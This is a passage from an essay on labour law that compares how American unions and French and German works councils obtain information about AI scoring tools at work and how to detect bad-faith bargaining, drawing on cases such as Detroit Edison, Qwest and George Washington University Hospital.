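An employer can avoid this rule by not claiming that it is unable to pay. Judge Levin Campbell wrote in *Teleprompter Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* that an employer can ordinarily keep its profits private, but may lose that right by claiming economic incapacity. The insurer might therefore have to disclose its finances if it told the union that it could not afford its claims department without the tool, but probably not if it said that the tool would make it more competitive. Truitt's reasoning should still be useful on matters other than money. If the insurer claims that the tool judges letters as fairly as an experienced supervisor, the union can ask for the comparison behind that claim.

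Qwest, a telecoms company, scored its technicians in Seattle with software called Link2Success and disciplined some of them for low scores. Two bodies of the Communications Workers of America challenged the discipline and requested information in August and September 2021. In *Qwest Corporation, a Subsidiary of Lumen Technologies, Inc* (2026), the NLRB ordered the company to hand over the parts of its supervisors' handbook that set out how managers judged a technician's performance, but not the rest.

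The union had less success with a question about parking. Christopher Walker, a local officer, asked for documents showing that the software allowed for the time it takes to find a space in a congested city centre. Managers replied that the credit for each job came from the average time such jobs took over a year, which included parking and traffic, and that they could not break the average down. A company analyst testified that it was "all lumped together". The administrative law judge who first heard the case ruled that the company had not searched properly. The Board reversed her because the company had shown that the documents did not exist.

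The ruling is sensible as law, since nobody can hand over a document that was never written. But Walker's question was a good one, because a company-wide average may well penalise people who work downtown, and the company did not have to find out whether it did. An insurer that has never measured its tool's errors could likewise reply that it has no record of them to hand over. The Board does expect employers to make a reasonable effort to get relevant information from business partners who hold it, which should cover a vendor's existing test results. That does not help if nobody has run a test, so the union would do better to propose one during bargaining, before the scores have any consequences.

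A third request in the case concerned failures of the app that sent technicians to jobs. The company listed two outages in July 2021, the only ones the IT department had on record, but Walker had personally had trouble on eight other dates. The Board sent this part back for new findings because the witnesses disagreed about whether a manager had ever told Walker that IT had no other records. A log contains only what it was designed to record, and staff who use a system every day may know about faults that it misses.

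The Board recently held that employers need not give unions material covered by attorney-client privilege, and experts quoted in Law360's *NLRB Privilege Ruling Could Shift Fights Over Info Requests* expect more disputes about what the privilege covers. An insurer that commissions an audit of its tool through its lawyers may claim the privilege to try to keep the audit private. In June 2026 the Board also left in place a rule that generally exempts each side's notes of contract talks from disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Retains Disclosure Exemption for Bargaining Notes* (2026).

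### A secret test in Michigan

The hardest American cases are about information that is relevant but confidential. The closest precedent for a vendor's proprietary scoring model is *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a secret aptitude test. The electricity company Detroit Edison had six openings for people to look after the instruments at its power plant in Monroe, Michigan. Ten employees at the plant applied, but all scored below the pass mark of 10.3, and the company filled the jobs from outside their bargaining unit. The contract promised promotion by seniority unless the candidates' abilities were significantly different. The union went to arbitration and asked to see the test.

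The company gave the union its psychologists' studies comparing test scores with supervisors' ratings of people already doing the job, a consultant's report on the testing programme, sample questions, the scoring procedure and a list of scores without names. It withheld the real questions, the answer sheets and the scores with names attached. It offered to show the test to a psychologist of the union's choice, and to release the score of any employee who signed a waiver. The union declined both, arguing that it should not have to hire an outsider for ordinary grievance work.

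The Board ordered the company to give everything to the union directly, on condition that the union kept the test secret and returned it afterwards. The Supreme Court rejected this order by five votes to four on the test and six to three on the named scores. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the secrecy conditions would protect the test only as far as penalties could enforce them, and he doubted that a court could punish the union for breaking them. On the scores, he cited people's sensitivity about their own competence and evidence that some low scorers had left the company after harassment. He held that a union's need for relevant information does not always override every other legitimate interest. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, the Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce direct delivery of the test.

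The ruling is of limited help to employers. Detroit Edison had failed to argue before the Board that the test questions were irrelevant, so the justices decided only how it should disclose them, not whether it had to. Stewart also relied on the lack of any evidence that the company had invented its confidentiality concern to obstruct the union.

Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought the cost of a compulsory expert might lead a union to give up on information it needed. He also objected that the arrangement would make a psychologist a partner in handling grievances, a role Congress had given to the union. And if individuals refused to release their scores, the union might be unable to spot a pattern of bias.

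An insurer could follow Detroit Edison's example by letting an independent expert examine the vendor's model under a confidentiality agreement, and a union that refused such an offer would probably lose. But Detroit Edison's argument for secrecy was unusually good, because a candidate who has seen the test questions can prepare the answers. A claims handler who knows the scoring criteria could likewise write letters just to score well. Still, the insurer should want handlers to follow criteria that describe a good letter, and if following them produces bad letters, the union has found a fault in the tool. The Board's order in the Qwest case also supports sharing the criteria, since it required their disclosure.

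Scores for everyday work that managers already see also seem less sensitive than the result of an aptitude test, and a union can avoid the argument by first asking for the scores without names. White's point about cost applies more strongly to AI than to a paper test. An American union normally pays its own expert, and a local with a few hundred members may not be able to afford one who can examine a machine-learning system.

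### Documents and experts in France and Germany

French employers must provide information without waiting for a request. Article L.2312-15 of the Labour Code entitles the CSE to precise written information, enough time to study it, and a reasoned reply to its comments. If the council thinks the information is inadequate, it can ask the president of the local court to order the employer to supply what is missing. The court uses an accelerated procedure that leads to a full decision, unlike the urgent proceedings that produced the rulings on AI tools.

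The difficulty is that the council has only one month to give its opinion unless an agreement sets a different period, or two months if it appoints an expert, and going to court does not suspend this period. A judge can extend it if the council had particular trouble getting the information it needed, but only if the council sued before the period expired, as the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris pointed out in the France Télévisions case. A council with one month that spends three weeks asking for a missing impact assessment therefore has about a week left to sue. The new period begins when the missing documents arrive.

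The councils at France Télévisions and CS Group each asked for a consultation and for documents in a single lawsuit, but neither got the documents. The Paris judge refused because the consultation had not yet begun, and the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre refused because such a request belongs in the accelerated procedure. A council whose employer refuses to consult may therefore need two lawsuits, one to open the consultation and another to get information for it.

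The council can also appoint an expert. Solidaires, a French union federation, explains the options in a guide to AI for staff representatives. The most direct is an expert on the introduction of a new technology, with the employer paying 80 per cent and the council 20 per cent. If the tool is already running, the employer may object that there is no introduction left to study. The council can then appoint an expert for the yearly consultation on employment and working conditions, which also covers existing tools. The employer pays the full fee, but the expert must be an accountant. An expert on a serious health risk is harder to obtain, because the council must prove that the risk already exists.

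The CS Group council knew so little about the two programs that it asked the court, if its main request failed, to appoint an expert to find out whether they used AI, how their algorithms worked, and whether they could be used to evaluate or monitor employees. The judge ordered a consultation, so she did not have to decide whether to appoint one.

German law deals with the expert more simply. Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to consult the works council and supply the necessary documents. A council can normally bring in an expert only if its work calls for one, which the employer can dispute. Since 2021, section 80(3) has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays. The two sides must still agree on the expert, the task and the fee, so a reluctant employer can contest those terms. It can also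 argue that the tool is not AI, though that may be harder if the vendor markets it as AI.

### European rules on algorithms at work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive has more detailed disclosure rules than any of these. It applies to work organised through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. A platform must explain in plain language which automated systems monitor people or make decisions about them, what kinds of data they use and decisions they make, and the main factors and how much each one counts. It must also give the grounds on which a system can suspend an account or refuse payment. Workers' representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays for the expert if the cost is proportionate.

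Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In mid-November OnLabor still described it as not yet fully applicable, so evidence of how these rules work in practice will not be available for some time. The insurer's staff cannot rely on the rules because they are not platform workers. If they could, the insurer would have to tell them whether length was one of the main factors in the score, and how much it counted.

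Data protection law already requires some of this disclosure from every employer. OnLabor reports that in 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about 2.5 million euros each because their algorithms scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act will add little by itself, because it requires only notice of a high-risk system, and not until December 2027. The Act's rules for vendors may help representatives more. OnLabor notes that the high-risk requirements fall mainly on vendors, and that a system's design affects whether employers can meet their own obligations. Vendors will have to give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and any changes planned in advance. The insurer will then find it harder to claim ignorance,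 and its works council can ask for the instructions too.

The table compares the rules on expert help.

| Who needs help | Conditions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| American union | May hire whom it likes; an employer may insist on an expert for secret material | The union |
| French works council, new technology | Best appointed before the tool is in use | Employer 80%, council 20% |
| French works council, yearly consultation | Covers tools already in use; the expert must be an accountant | Employer |
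| German works council | Whenever it has to assess AI, on terms agreed with the employer | Employer |
| Platform workers' representatives | As far as they need help to examine the matter | Platform, if it has over 250 workers in the country |

### What to disclose about an AI system

The works council at France Télévisions asked for nearly thirty items about MedIAGen alone, from the budget to the ergonomic effects. No court has approved the list, since the judge never considered its merits, but it is a good inventory of what representatives want to know. The next table condenses the list into eight subjects, applies them to the insurer and adds who is likely to have each answer.

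| Subject | What the insurer should hand over | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The business case that went to the directors, with the budget and timetable | Insurer |
| Data | What the tool reads and stores, and the data protection impact assessment if there is one | Insurer |
| Scoring | The main factors in a score, their rough weight and any pass mark | Vendor and insurer |
| Decisions affected | Who sees the scores, whether they count for appraisal, pay or discipline, and who can overrule them | Insurer |
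| Error rates | Results of a test on the insurer's own letters, by type of claim and group of staff | Nobody, until somebody runs the test |
| Staffing and workload | Expected changes in posts, time needed to check the tool's drafts, training | Insurer |
| Vendor limits | Contract terms on inspection and maintenance, and functions the insurer cannot switch off | Insurer, in the contract |
| Planned changes | Features not yet in use, and how much notice the vendor gives of an update | Vendor and insurer |

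The France Télévisions council asked which measures the company had taken to make the answers reliable. A measured error rate is more useful, because a company can describe its measures at length without showing whether they work. The rate also has to be broken down by type of claim. If complicated claims make up a tenth of all letters, a tool that misjudges 30 per cent of them and about 2 per cent of the others has an overall error rate of only 5 per cent. The handlers who specialise in complicated claims would then have a serious grievance that the overall figure hides.

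Representatives should ask for original documents where they can. In the CS Group case, the judge gave limited weight to an email in which one vendor listed the functions of another vendor's product.

Disclosure has to continue after the launch. Solidaires advises councils to ask at every update whether it changes working conditions, the organisation of work, health and safety, or the environmental impact, and expects the answer to be yes nearly every time. That expectation goes too far, as the ruling on France Télévisions' updated chatbot suggests, but the questions are quick to ask, and an employer can answer them in a paragraph if the update is minor.

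### Whether disclosure happens, and whether it matters

Court cases show how long a refusal to disclose can last, but not how often employers disclose what they should, because a council or union that gets its documents has no reason to sue. The Board decided the Qwest case more than four years after the requests, and by then the administrative law judge who had heard the evidence had retired. *Exxon Must Hand Over Work Info To Union, NLRB Judge Says* (Brill, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in January 2026 that Exxon Mobil had unlawfully withheld information a union local requested between 2021 and 2023. Delay alone can break the law. In May 2026 the Board found that a Puerto Rican maintenance company had been unlawfully slow to supply data on pay rises (Bloomberg Government, 2026). But a ruling after four years is of little use to somebody questioning an AI tool, since the vendor will probably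 have replaced the model several times.

The French union Solidaires makes a similar complaint, writing that employers often share only part of what they know about how AI tools work, what data the tools use, how they monitor staff and how they will affect jobs. This is a general impression, given without figures in a guide that urges councils to appoint experts. It fits the Infopro redundancies, in which the labour authority pressed for more time because the councils' experts still lacked documents.

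The Detroit Edison dispute offers some evidence on whether disclosure changes anything, because the union went to arbitration with only part of the information it wanted. The arbitrator found the test a valid predictor of performance and thought the missing test questions had not harmed the union's case. But the company's own validation statistics persuaded him that the pass mark was too high, since it excluded people who would probably have done the job well. He ordered the company to give applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3 a chance to show other qualifications. Three people had scored in this range, and one was promoted.

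So the statistics, which the company had disclosed without a court order, helped to change one person's job, while the parties fought over the questions up to the Supreme Court. One case cannot show that the questions were unimportant. The administrative law judge thought the union could not check for built-in bias without them, and he had some reason for concern, because a federal court had found in 1973 that aptitude tests the company used for other jobs violated civil rights law, although the litigation continued on appeal. Still, the arbitration suggests that a union with little money should start by examining how well a scoring tool's scores match good work and where the pass mark sits, since these are easier to argue about than the model's internal workings.

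### Too much paper

Employers can reasonably object that a list of thirty items costs a lot to answer and that few people will read the answers, since most representatives have another job. An employer can also exploit the representatives' lack of time by delivering a thousand pages of vendor documentation at the start of a one-month consultation. This meets its duty to inform while making sure that nobody understands the plan. A longer list would make this easier.

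An expert can read the thousand pages, but using one creates two problems. The first is that experts can be used to delay. Solidaires openly recommends them partly because they slow down deployments, so employers who suspect a delaying tactic will sometimes be right. French rules limit this tactic, since an expert normally adds only a month to the consultation and the council usually pays a fifth of the fee for a new-technology expert. The second problem, which White saw in Detroit Edison, is that representatives who cannot follow the expert's report may forward it to management as their opinion. The people who know the work are then no longer part of the discussion.

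It helps to begin with short answers to the questions in the table, written for a claims handler, and to make the full documents available to anyone who wants them, including the expert. The insurer can leave out the model's code, which would be of no use to most representatives, but it should include error rates and the decisions that depend on the scores. The expert could start by taking ten real letters, including a few on complicated claims, and explaining to the council why each got its score. If neither the expert nor the vendor can do that, the council can cite this in its opinion.

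## Telling a real exchange from going through the motions

A well-informed union or works council may still be talking to managers who made up their minds months ago. Managers are unlikely to testify that the meetings were for show, so judges have to infer this from minutes, emails and successive drafts. In the United States, section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act requires neither side to agree or concede. An employer can therefore lawfully refuse everything the union asks for, and the refusals alone cannot prove that the talks were a pretence.

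The Supreme Court applied this restriction in *NLRB v. American National Insurance* (1952). The company held out for a clause that left promotions, discipline and work schedules to management and kept them out of arbitration. The Board treated this insistence as unlawful in itself. The Court disagreed, because such clauses were common and the Board was not supposed to judge either side's proposed terms. Whether the company had bargained in good faith depended on the facts. By the same logic, an insurer does not break the law merely by holding out for the right to choose and configure its own software. The Court held in *H.K. Porter* (1970) that even when the Board finds bad faith, it cannot write a term into the contract.

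The duty to bargain would be worthless, though, if employers only had to show up. In 1953, the federal appeals court in Boston ruled on a case about Reed & Prince, a Massachusetts maker of nuts and bolts. It held that the National Labor Relations Board could not force a concession on any particular issue, but that the employer had to make "some reasonable effort in some direction" to settle its differences with the union. The Board therefore has to judge the employer's effort without requiring a particular result.

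### The signs of surface bargaining

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) distinguishes real bargaining from pretence by examining the employer's whole conduct, at the bargaining table and away from it. It asks whether the employer is bargaining hard for a contract it wants or trying to prevent any contract at all. An employer that is only pretending to bargain may want an impasse, since it could then impose its own terms. The usual list of signs of bad faith comes from the NLRB's *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984): delaying tactics, unreasonable demands, unilateral changes to mandatory subjects, efforts to bypass the union, negotiators without enough authority, withdrawal of terms already agreed, and arbitrary scheduling of meetings. Unlawfully refusing to provide information also counts.

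The Atlanta case shows how much an employer can refuse. The union represented the hotel's maintenance staff, and negotiations began on 13 May 1983. Five days later the hotel's spokesman, Jack Colorton, rejected all the union's proposals "categorically", asked to extend the old contract for a year, and talked about the economy for about 45 minutes. He asked for the extension again at meeting after meeting, and through a federal mediator. In October the hotel's lawyer offered a rise of 20 cents an hour, starting the following May. When the union's negotiator said he saw no change in the hotel's position, Colorton replied, "Well, that fulfills our obligation."

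An administrative law judge found bad faith, but the Board reversed him, finding none of the listed signs. It gave the hotel credit for 13 meetings, the 20-cent offer, the parties' successful bargaining in the past, and an agreement in principle about unused sick leave. The Board wrote that ruling otherwise would in effect require every employer to improve on its last contract. An employer may stand firm because it reasonably thinks its position is fair, or simply because it thinks it is strong enough to get its way.

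The 13 meetings are poor evidence for the ruling, since the hotel used most of them to repeat itself. The better argument is that the hotel proposed a one-year extension of the old contract, which the union could have signed. The offer was disappointing, but the staff would have kept every right they had under the old contract.

Surface bargaining is different from empty consultation. An employer whose mind is closed about every term can still be bargaining lawfully if it wants a contract on those terms. But the Atlanta talks come close to an empty ritual when judged as a consultation. American law can tolerate closed minds because a union can apply pressure in other ways, above all by striking. People who have only a right to be consulted can only try to persuade. A judge who uses the American signs to assess a consultation over AI should therefore be stricter about whether managers were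 open to persuasion than the Board was with the hotel.

### One hospital, two opposite findings

The union 1199SEIU had represented about 150 cleaning, linen, food service and outpatient centre workers at George Washington University Hospital in Washington, D.C., for more than twenty years without a strike. The two sides had reached each of their last two contracts within a week and without lawyers, according to *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Board. When the hospital opened talks on a new contract in November 2016, it called the old one antiquated and went on to propose changes to 19 of the 20 non-economic provisions in it. The talks lasted almost two years and 30 meetings.

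In December 2016 the hospital proposed a management-rights clause. Under it, the hospital could give unlimited amounts of the staff's work to supervisors or contractors, search employees without notice, discipline them without cause, change their benefits at any time and decide how much of their work would be done at all. The following February the union accepted 22 of the clause's 26 subsections and asked for changes to the rest. In late March the hospital restored nearly all of its original wording and added only that it would receive the union's "constructive suggestions", which it would consider "in its sole discretion".

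A day later the hospital made two more proposals. One banned strikes and picketing, even in response to a breach of the contract or of federal law. The other replaced binding arbitration with nonbinding mediation, including in disputes over dismissals, which the hospital had offered in January to send to arbitration. It maintained all three proposals for 14 months. It also took more than a year to answer the union's opening proposal on wages, and it told staff that nobody would get a rise until they had a new contract.

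The union filed a charge in March 2018. In June the hospital dropped the strike ban but reserved the right to bring it back if the two sides agreed on arbitration. On 25 October it received a petition against the union signed by 81 of the 156 employees. It stopped recognising the union the next day, cancelled the remaining meetings and soon introduced new pay rates on its own.

Together, the three proposals would have required a hospital cleaner to give up two legal rights and receive nothing comparable in return. Without a contract, the hospital must bargain with her union before changing her benefits, and she can strike. Under the hospital's proposed contract, it could change her benefits without telling the union, she could not strike or picket, and no arbitrator could overrule the hospital. Unions often promise not to strike, but they normally get binding arbitration in return.

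In *District Hospital Partners, L.P. d/b/a The George Washington University Hospital* (2024), the NLRB inferred bad faith by comparing the employer's package of proposals with the rights employees would have under the law without a contract. If a package leaves employees with substantially fewer rights, no sensible union will sign it, and an employer that insists on it cannot seriously expect agreement. This comparison works around the restriction in section 8(d) because the Board does not have to decide whether any single clause is fair. It also does not need to find an email in which a manager admits the plan.

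But the Board had earlier reached the opposite result on the same record. The administrative law judge who heard the witnesses in 2019 found bad faith. On 30 April 2021 the Board reversed him by two votes to one and held that the hospital had bargained hard but lawfully. The NLRB (2021) noted in its summary of the decision that none of the hospital's proposals was unlawful. The table shows how the two majorities read the same events.

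| What happened | The 2021 majority | The 2024 majority |
|---|---|---|
| 30 meetings over almost two years | Long talks and many proposals did not fit with bad faith | The hospital spent 14 months of them insisting on a package that no union could accept |
| The union accepted 22 of 26 subsections on management rights | The bargaining was making progress | The hospital responded by restoring almost all of its original text |
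| The union rejected the hospital's terms | It turned them down too quickly to find out whether the hospital would move | It had engaged with them, and did not have to keep up a charade |

The Board vacated the 2021 decision in July 2023 because of a conflict of interest, not because anyone found a mistake in this reasoning. William Emanuel, one of the two members in the majority, owned shares in a healthcare mutual fund that held stock in the hospital's parent company. Federal law bars officials from deciding cases in which they have a financial interest, whether or not they know of it. On 8 May 2024 a new panel found bad faith by two votes to one. The dissenter, Marvin Kaplan, thought the Board should have left the 2021 decision in place, and took no position on whether it was right.

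On 27 June 2025 a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2024 finding. The court asks whether substantial evidence supports the Board, and it will not overturn the Board's choice between two reasonable views of the facts even if the judges would have chosen differently. The panel therefore did not need to decide whether the 2021 majority's reading of the evidence would also have survived review.

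Of the four Board members who took a position on the merits, two found bad faith and two did not, splitting by party. Soon after the 2021 ruling, the management-side lawyer Mastrony correctly predicted in *Aggressive vs. Bad Faith Bargaining* that the dissent by Lauren McFerran, the Democratic chair, showed where the Board might go once President Biden had filled its vacancies. Still, the party split does not make the test arbitrary. In May 2020, when all its members were Republicans, the Board inferred bad faith from a very similar trio of proposals in *Altura Communication Solutions*. Members of both parties accept that proposals can show bad faith, but disagree about when a particular set does. That disagreement creates nearly all the uncertainty for an employer planning its negotiations or a union deciding whether to file a charge.

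In August 2025, the hospital asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel had departed from D.C. Circuit and Supreme Court precedent, according to Law360's running page on the case, *District Hospital Partners, L.P., et al v. NLRB* (2024). The outcome of the request is unclear.

The principle itself is also being challenged. In April 2026 the publisher of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Board may infer bad faith from proposals alone, according to Mealey's *Exiting Post-Gazette Publisher Wants Review Of NLRB Decision In Labor Dispute* (2026). The NLRB urged the Court not to take the case in its *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2026). A ruling for the publisher would remove the basis of the hospital finding, because the 2024 majority expressly did not rely on anything the hospital did away from the table. The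 Board's membership also changed again in 2026, when the Senate confirmed a third Republican. In *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*, Law360 expects the Board to start rethinking the union-friendly precedents of the Biden years.

As part of its package, the hospital offered to receive "constructive suggestions" and consider them as it saw fit, which in effect would have replaced bargaining with consultation. The Board dismissed this wording as creating no bargaining obligation at all. This matters for anyone who has only a right to be consulted, because many AI consultation policies promise about the same.

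### General Electric's first and final offer

The hospital's managers said little about why they needed such sweeping powers, whereas General Electric explained its decisions at length and still lost. From the late 1940s its vice president Lemuel Boulware, who came from marketing, had the company prepare its labour contracts much as it did its consumer products. *Good Faith in Labor Negotiations* (Gross, Cullen and Hanslowe, 1968) describes the method, which became known as Boulwarism. The company surveyed its employees, collected reports from supervisors, studied settlements at other firms and read the union's demands. It then made one offer, which it considered full and fair, and announced that it would not improve the offer merely to avoid a strike. It would change the offer if the union proved a factual error or if circumstances shifted drastically during the talks.

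The company also promoted the offer directly to the workforce. During the 1960 negotiations, it sent employees at its plant in Schenectady, New York, 246 written communications. The main union struck, but the strike collapsed within three weeks, and the company conceded almost nothing beyond its original offer.

In 1964 the Board ruled that General Electric had bargained in bad faith by combining a firm first offer with a publicity campaign. It did not hold that either was unlawful on its own. Together, they had let the company avoid real negotiation and press the union through the employees, when it should have dealt with the union as the employees' representative. On this view, a company that wants a contract can still break the law if it arrives with "a predetermined resolve not to budge". The Board complained that General Electric had reduced the union from a joint participant to an adviser.

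In 1969 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the decision, over a partial dissent. The majority was mainly concerned that a company could advertise its firmness so widely that it could no longer change its position, even if it wanted to.

Gross and colleagues, writing before the appeal ruling, thought the Board was wrong. The 1960 offer contained two pay rises, better pensions and insurance, and a new programme for laid-off workers, and 43 other unions accepted it. The Board never asked whether it was a good offer. They pointed out that the Board may use the terms of a miserly offer as evidence of bad faith, but treats the terms of a decent one as irrelevant. That looks one-sided. The Board's best answer is that the law gives employees a say in their terms as well as decent terms, and a company can make a generous offer without giving them any say.

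On paper, General Electric's method comes close to an acceptable consultation. The company gathered views before deciding, explained itself and promised to correct mistakes. Whether the promise meant anything depends on how often the company kept it, and many of its postwar settlements ended up very near the first offer. This might mean that its research was so good that the union found few errors, or that the company would not admit to any. The settlements alone cannot show which explanation is right. A list of the errors the union alleged, with the company's response to each, would be more useful.

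Employers who introduce AI are likely to behave more like General Electric than like the hospital. The insurer might survey its claims staff about letter writing, base the scoring rules partly on their answers, publish a long page of questions and answers, and send cheerful weekly emails. None of that is improper. But if it has also told shareholders that scoring will start in September and save a stated sum, its managers could not change the plan by June without embarrassing themselves. This is the problem that worried the appeals court. Representatives can easily check for it by comparing the date of the first public commitment with the date of the first meeting.

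### Replies with reasons

Under European consultation law, judges can mostly avoid asking what the employer was thinking and look instead at what it produced. In France, the works council has a right to a reasoned reply while it prepares its opinion. After the council gives its opinion, the employer must also report what it did in response and why. The 2002 European directive also requires consultation to take place at the level of management that fits the subject, a condition that resembles one of the American signs.

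A judge can check from the file whether there is a reply and whether it addresses the council's objection, so nobody has to prove that the director of claims was insincere. A council can also complain while the consultation is still running, whereas an American union usually has to wait through months of meetings before the pattern is clear enough to prove.

How much the duty achieves depends on what counts as a reason. Suppose the insurer's council objects that the tool gives long letters lower scores. The insurer could reply that it has noted the council's concerns and remains convinced that the tool will benefit employees and customers, but it could give that reply to any objection to any tool. It could instead reply that it had the tool score 200 letters about flood claims, that those over two pages lost eight points on average, that it has asked the vendor to remove length from the criteria,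 and that it will not use scores for flood claims until the vendor has done so. The council can check those facts and hold the insurer to that commitment next year. If the insurer had tested the letters and found no effect, a refusal that included the figures would be just as good a reply.

Written reasons also help when the employer is hiding its purpose. An insurer that secretly plans to link scores to pay must either admit it in the reply or deny it in writing. If it denies the plan and then introduces the link, the council has strong evidence for demanding a new consultation.

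But an employer can give reasons without having considered the objection, and General Electric could easily have met a duty to give them. A language model can now draft fluent replies to thirty objections in a few minutes, so a long, polished reply no longer proves that anybody thought about it. Test results are harder to produce without doing the work. A council would do well to frame its objections so that the employer can only answer them with facts, for instance by asking how the tool scored ten named letters rather than whether it is fair.

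### Intent or a list of duties

Gross and colleagues wanted American law to move in a similar direction, though they were concerned more with conduct at the bargaining table than with written replies. They wrote that the Board and the courts were "too quick to condemn and too loath to punish". Their main example was the second Reed & Prince case. The Board had conceded that no single act by the company proved bad faith, but the overall picture was clear. The company delayed the first meeting for six weeks, which it blamed on holidays, had a stenographer take down every word, and was reluctant to agree on trivial matters such as space on a notice board. After talks broke down, it introduced a pay rise without telling the union. The evidence also included its handling of a request to deduct union dues from wages.

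Some of these acts were legal, and most people would now consider a verbatim record of meetings good practice. The critics' main objection is that if the Board uses lawful acts as evidence of an unlawful motive, it cannot order the employer to stop doing any of them. It can only order the employer to bargain in good faith from now on, which leaves the employer with no idea what to change. They wrote that in the General Electric case the Board had found the company guilty of "everything in general and nothing in particular".

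One proposal was to drop the test of overall conduct and rely on specific offences that the Board can name. Negotiators should give proper notice, meet at times that suit both sides, have some authority, supply relevant information, sign what they agree, and make reasonable counterproposals. Under this approach, the Board would still have ruled against the company in Reed & Prince, because it wrongly claimed that the law forbade it to deduct union dues, misstated its own leave policy, and insisted on copying half of a legal provision into the contract while refusing the other half. The Board could have ordered the company to correct each of these.

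In 1947 the House of Representatives passed a bill that defined bargaining as a list of steps, such as receiving and discussing proposals and putting agreements in writing. The final law instead kept the duty to bargain in good faith. In 1961 an independent study group argued that no statute could make parties bargain in good faith and that the law should stop trying.

An employer can also go through the motions of a checklist. One with a competent lawyer will give notice, send a director to the meetings, hand over the documents and make counterproposals that it knows the union cannot accept. The appeals court in the Reed & Prince case warned the Board not to be taken in by "the mere surface motions of collective bargaining". The hospital, for example, met the union 30 times and exchanged numerous written proposals. The only item on the critics' list that it would probably fail is the requirement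 that counterproposals be reasonable.

That item brings back much of the judgement that the list was meant to remove, as Gross and colleagues accepted. They thought the Board should condemn clearly unreasonable offers, approve clearly reasonable ones, and be cautious about everything in between. The Board's comparison with having no contract is arguably a good version of this modest approach, because it replaces a general sense of what is reasonable with a fixed point of reference.

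American law already contains some duties of the kind that the critics wanted. *Troutbrook Company LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) concerned a Brooklyn hotel whose lawyer refused to discuss pay, health benefits or pensions until the two sides had settled everything else. After six sessions over 11 months, they had not agreed on a single provision. The company argued that it sincerely wanted a contract and that its lawyer always negotiated this way. The court held that the company's sincerity was irrelevant, because the Supreme Court had established in *NLRB v. Katz* (1962) that an employer that refuses to discuss a mandatory subject breaks the law even if it sincerely wants an overall agreement.

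Judge Neomi Rao's dissent is a good defence of the broader test from an unexpected side. She thought the Board had in effect created a fixed rule against postponing economic subjects and had ignored the context. The parties were negotiating their first contract, during a pandemic, and the union had itself pressed the hotel to sign a standard industry-wide agreement. She argued that a rigid rule invites unions to complain to the Board during ordinary bargaining. The majority denied creating such a rule and pointed to the company's persistence over many months. So fixed duties can be unfair to employers as well as easy for them to satisfy, and employers too have an interest in having someone examine the whole negotiation.

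The *Troutbrook* problem is likely to come up often in consultation over AI. An insurer may be happy to discuss training, privacy notices and the user guide but postpone to "a later phase" any discussion of whether scores will affect pay. A rule that every important use of the tool must be open for discussion from the start would deal with this without anyone having to prove a motive. It would not deal with a manager who puts pay on the agenda, listens politely and changes nothing, so a judge would still have to weigh the whole record in such cases.

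### Scoring an invented record

Suppose the American insurer tells its union in February that it wants to start scoring claims letters in September. They meet eight times before the end of June without reaching agreement, and the union files a charge. The table compares the bargaining record with the signs listed in the Atlanta case.

| Sign | What the record contains | Weight against the insurer |
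|---|---|---|
| Delay | Replies within two weeks, except for one that took seven | Slight |
| Unreasonable demands | It wants to change the scoring criteria at its sole discretion during the contract | Moderate |
| Unilateral changes | It has kept the tool switched off for claims staff | None |
| Bypassing the union | Weekly emails to staff praise the tool but offer them no separate deal | Slight |
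| Lack of authority | The personnel manager can settle training but not the criteria; the claims director came to two meetings | Slight |
| Withdrawing agreed terms | It has kept its promise, made in April, that nobody will face discipline over a score alone | None |
| Arbitrary scheduling | Both sides chose the dates | None |

It also counts in the insurer's favour that an argument from the people affected changed its plan. In March the union brought in 40 letters about disputed flood claims, and the insurer then agreed to stop counting length against such letters. This record would very probably pass as hard bargaining, since the Atlanta hotel conceded less and won.

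The case becomes doubtful if one fact changes and the insurer takes back its promise about discipline in May without explanation. The Board does not treat every backward step as unlawful, but it counts one as evidence of bad faith if the employer gives no reason or a doubtful one. The hospital said that its original offer to arbitrate dismissals had been a mistake, and the 2024 majority did not believe it because the two sides had discussed that point in January. The insurer's withdrawal would carry little weight if it had explained that the promise would prevent it from acting against employees who feed the tool fake letters, and had offered a narrower version. Without a reason, the union has one clear sign of bad faith and several faint ones, and the insurer has one real concession in its favor.

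A second fact could change as well. In June the insurer demands that staff give up the right to strike over the tool and the right to take complaints about scores to an arbitrator. It still wants to alter the criteria whenever it likes. The union would have less say over scoring than it would with no contract, because without one the insurer would have to bargain before changing the criteria, and staff could strike. This is the hospital's package applied to a single subject. The members who decided the hospital case in 2024 would probably find bad faith. Those who decided it in 2021 might well stress that the insurer made a concession on flood claims and that staff could still go to arbitration about everything else.

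Neither change affects the number of meetings, the notice period or the documents the insurer handed over, so most of the critics' checklist gives the same result for all three versions. The checklist catches the June demand only if somebody judges the demand unreasonable, and it misses the withdrawal in May unless it includes a rule against going back on agreed terms. A duty to give reasons catches the withdrawal, because the file contains no explanation, but it could miss the June demand if the insurer attached a plausible page on why arbitrators should not second-guess software.

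## What happens when the two sides do not agree

The insurer's managers know from the start what will happen if the talks fail, which affects how carefully they listen. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool saves 40,000 euros a month under a three-year contract. The works council will accept it only if scores stay out of appraisals. The insurer expects this condition to cost 10,000 euros a month, or 360,000 euros over the contract.

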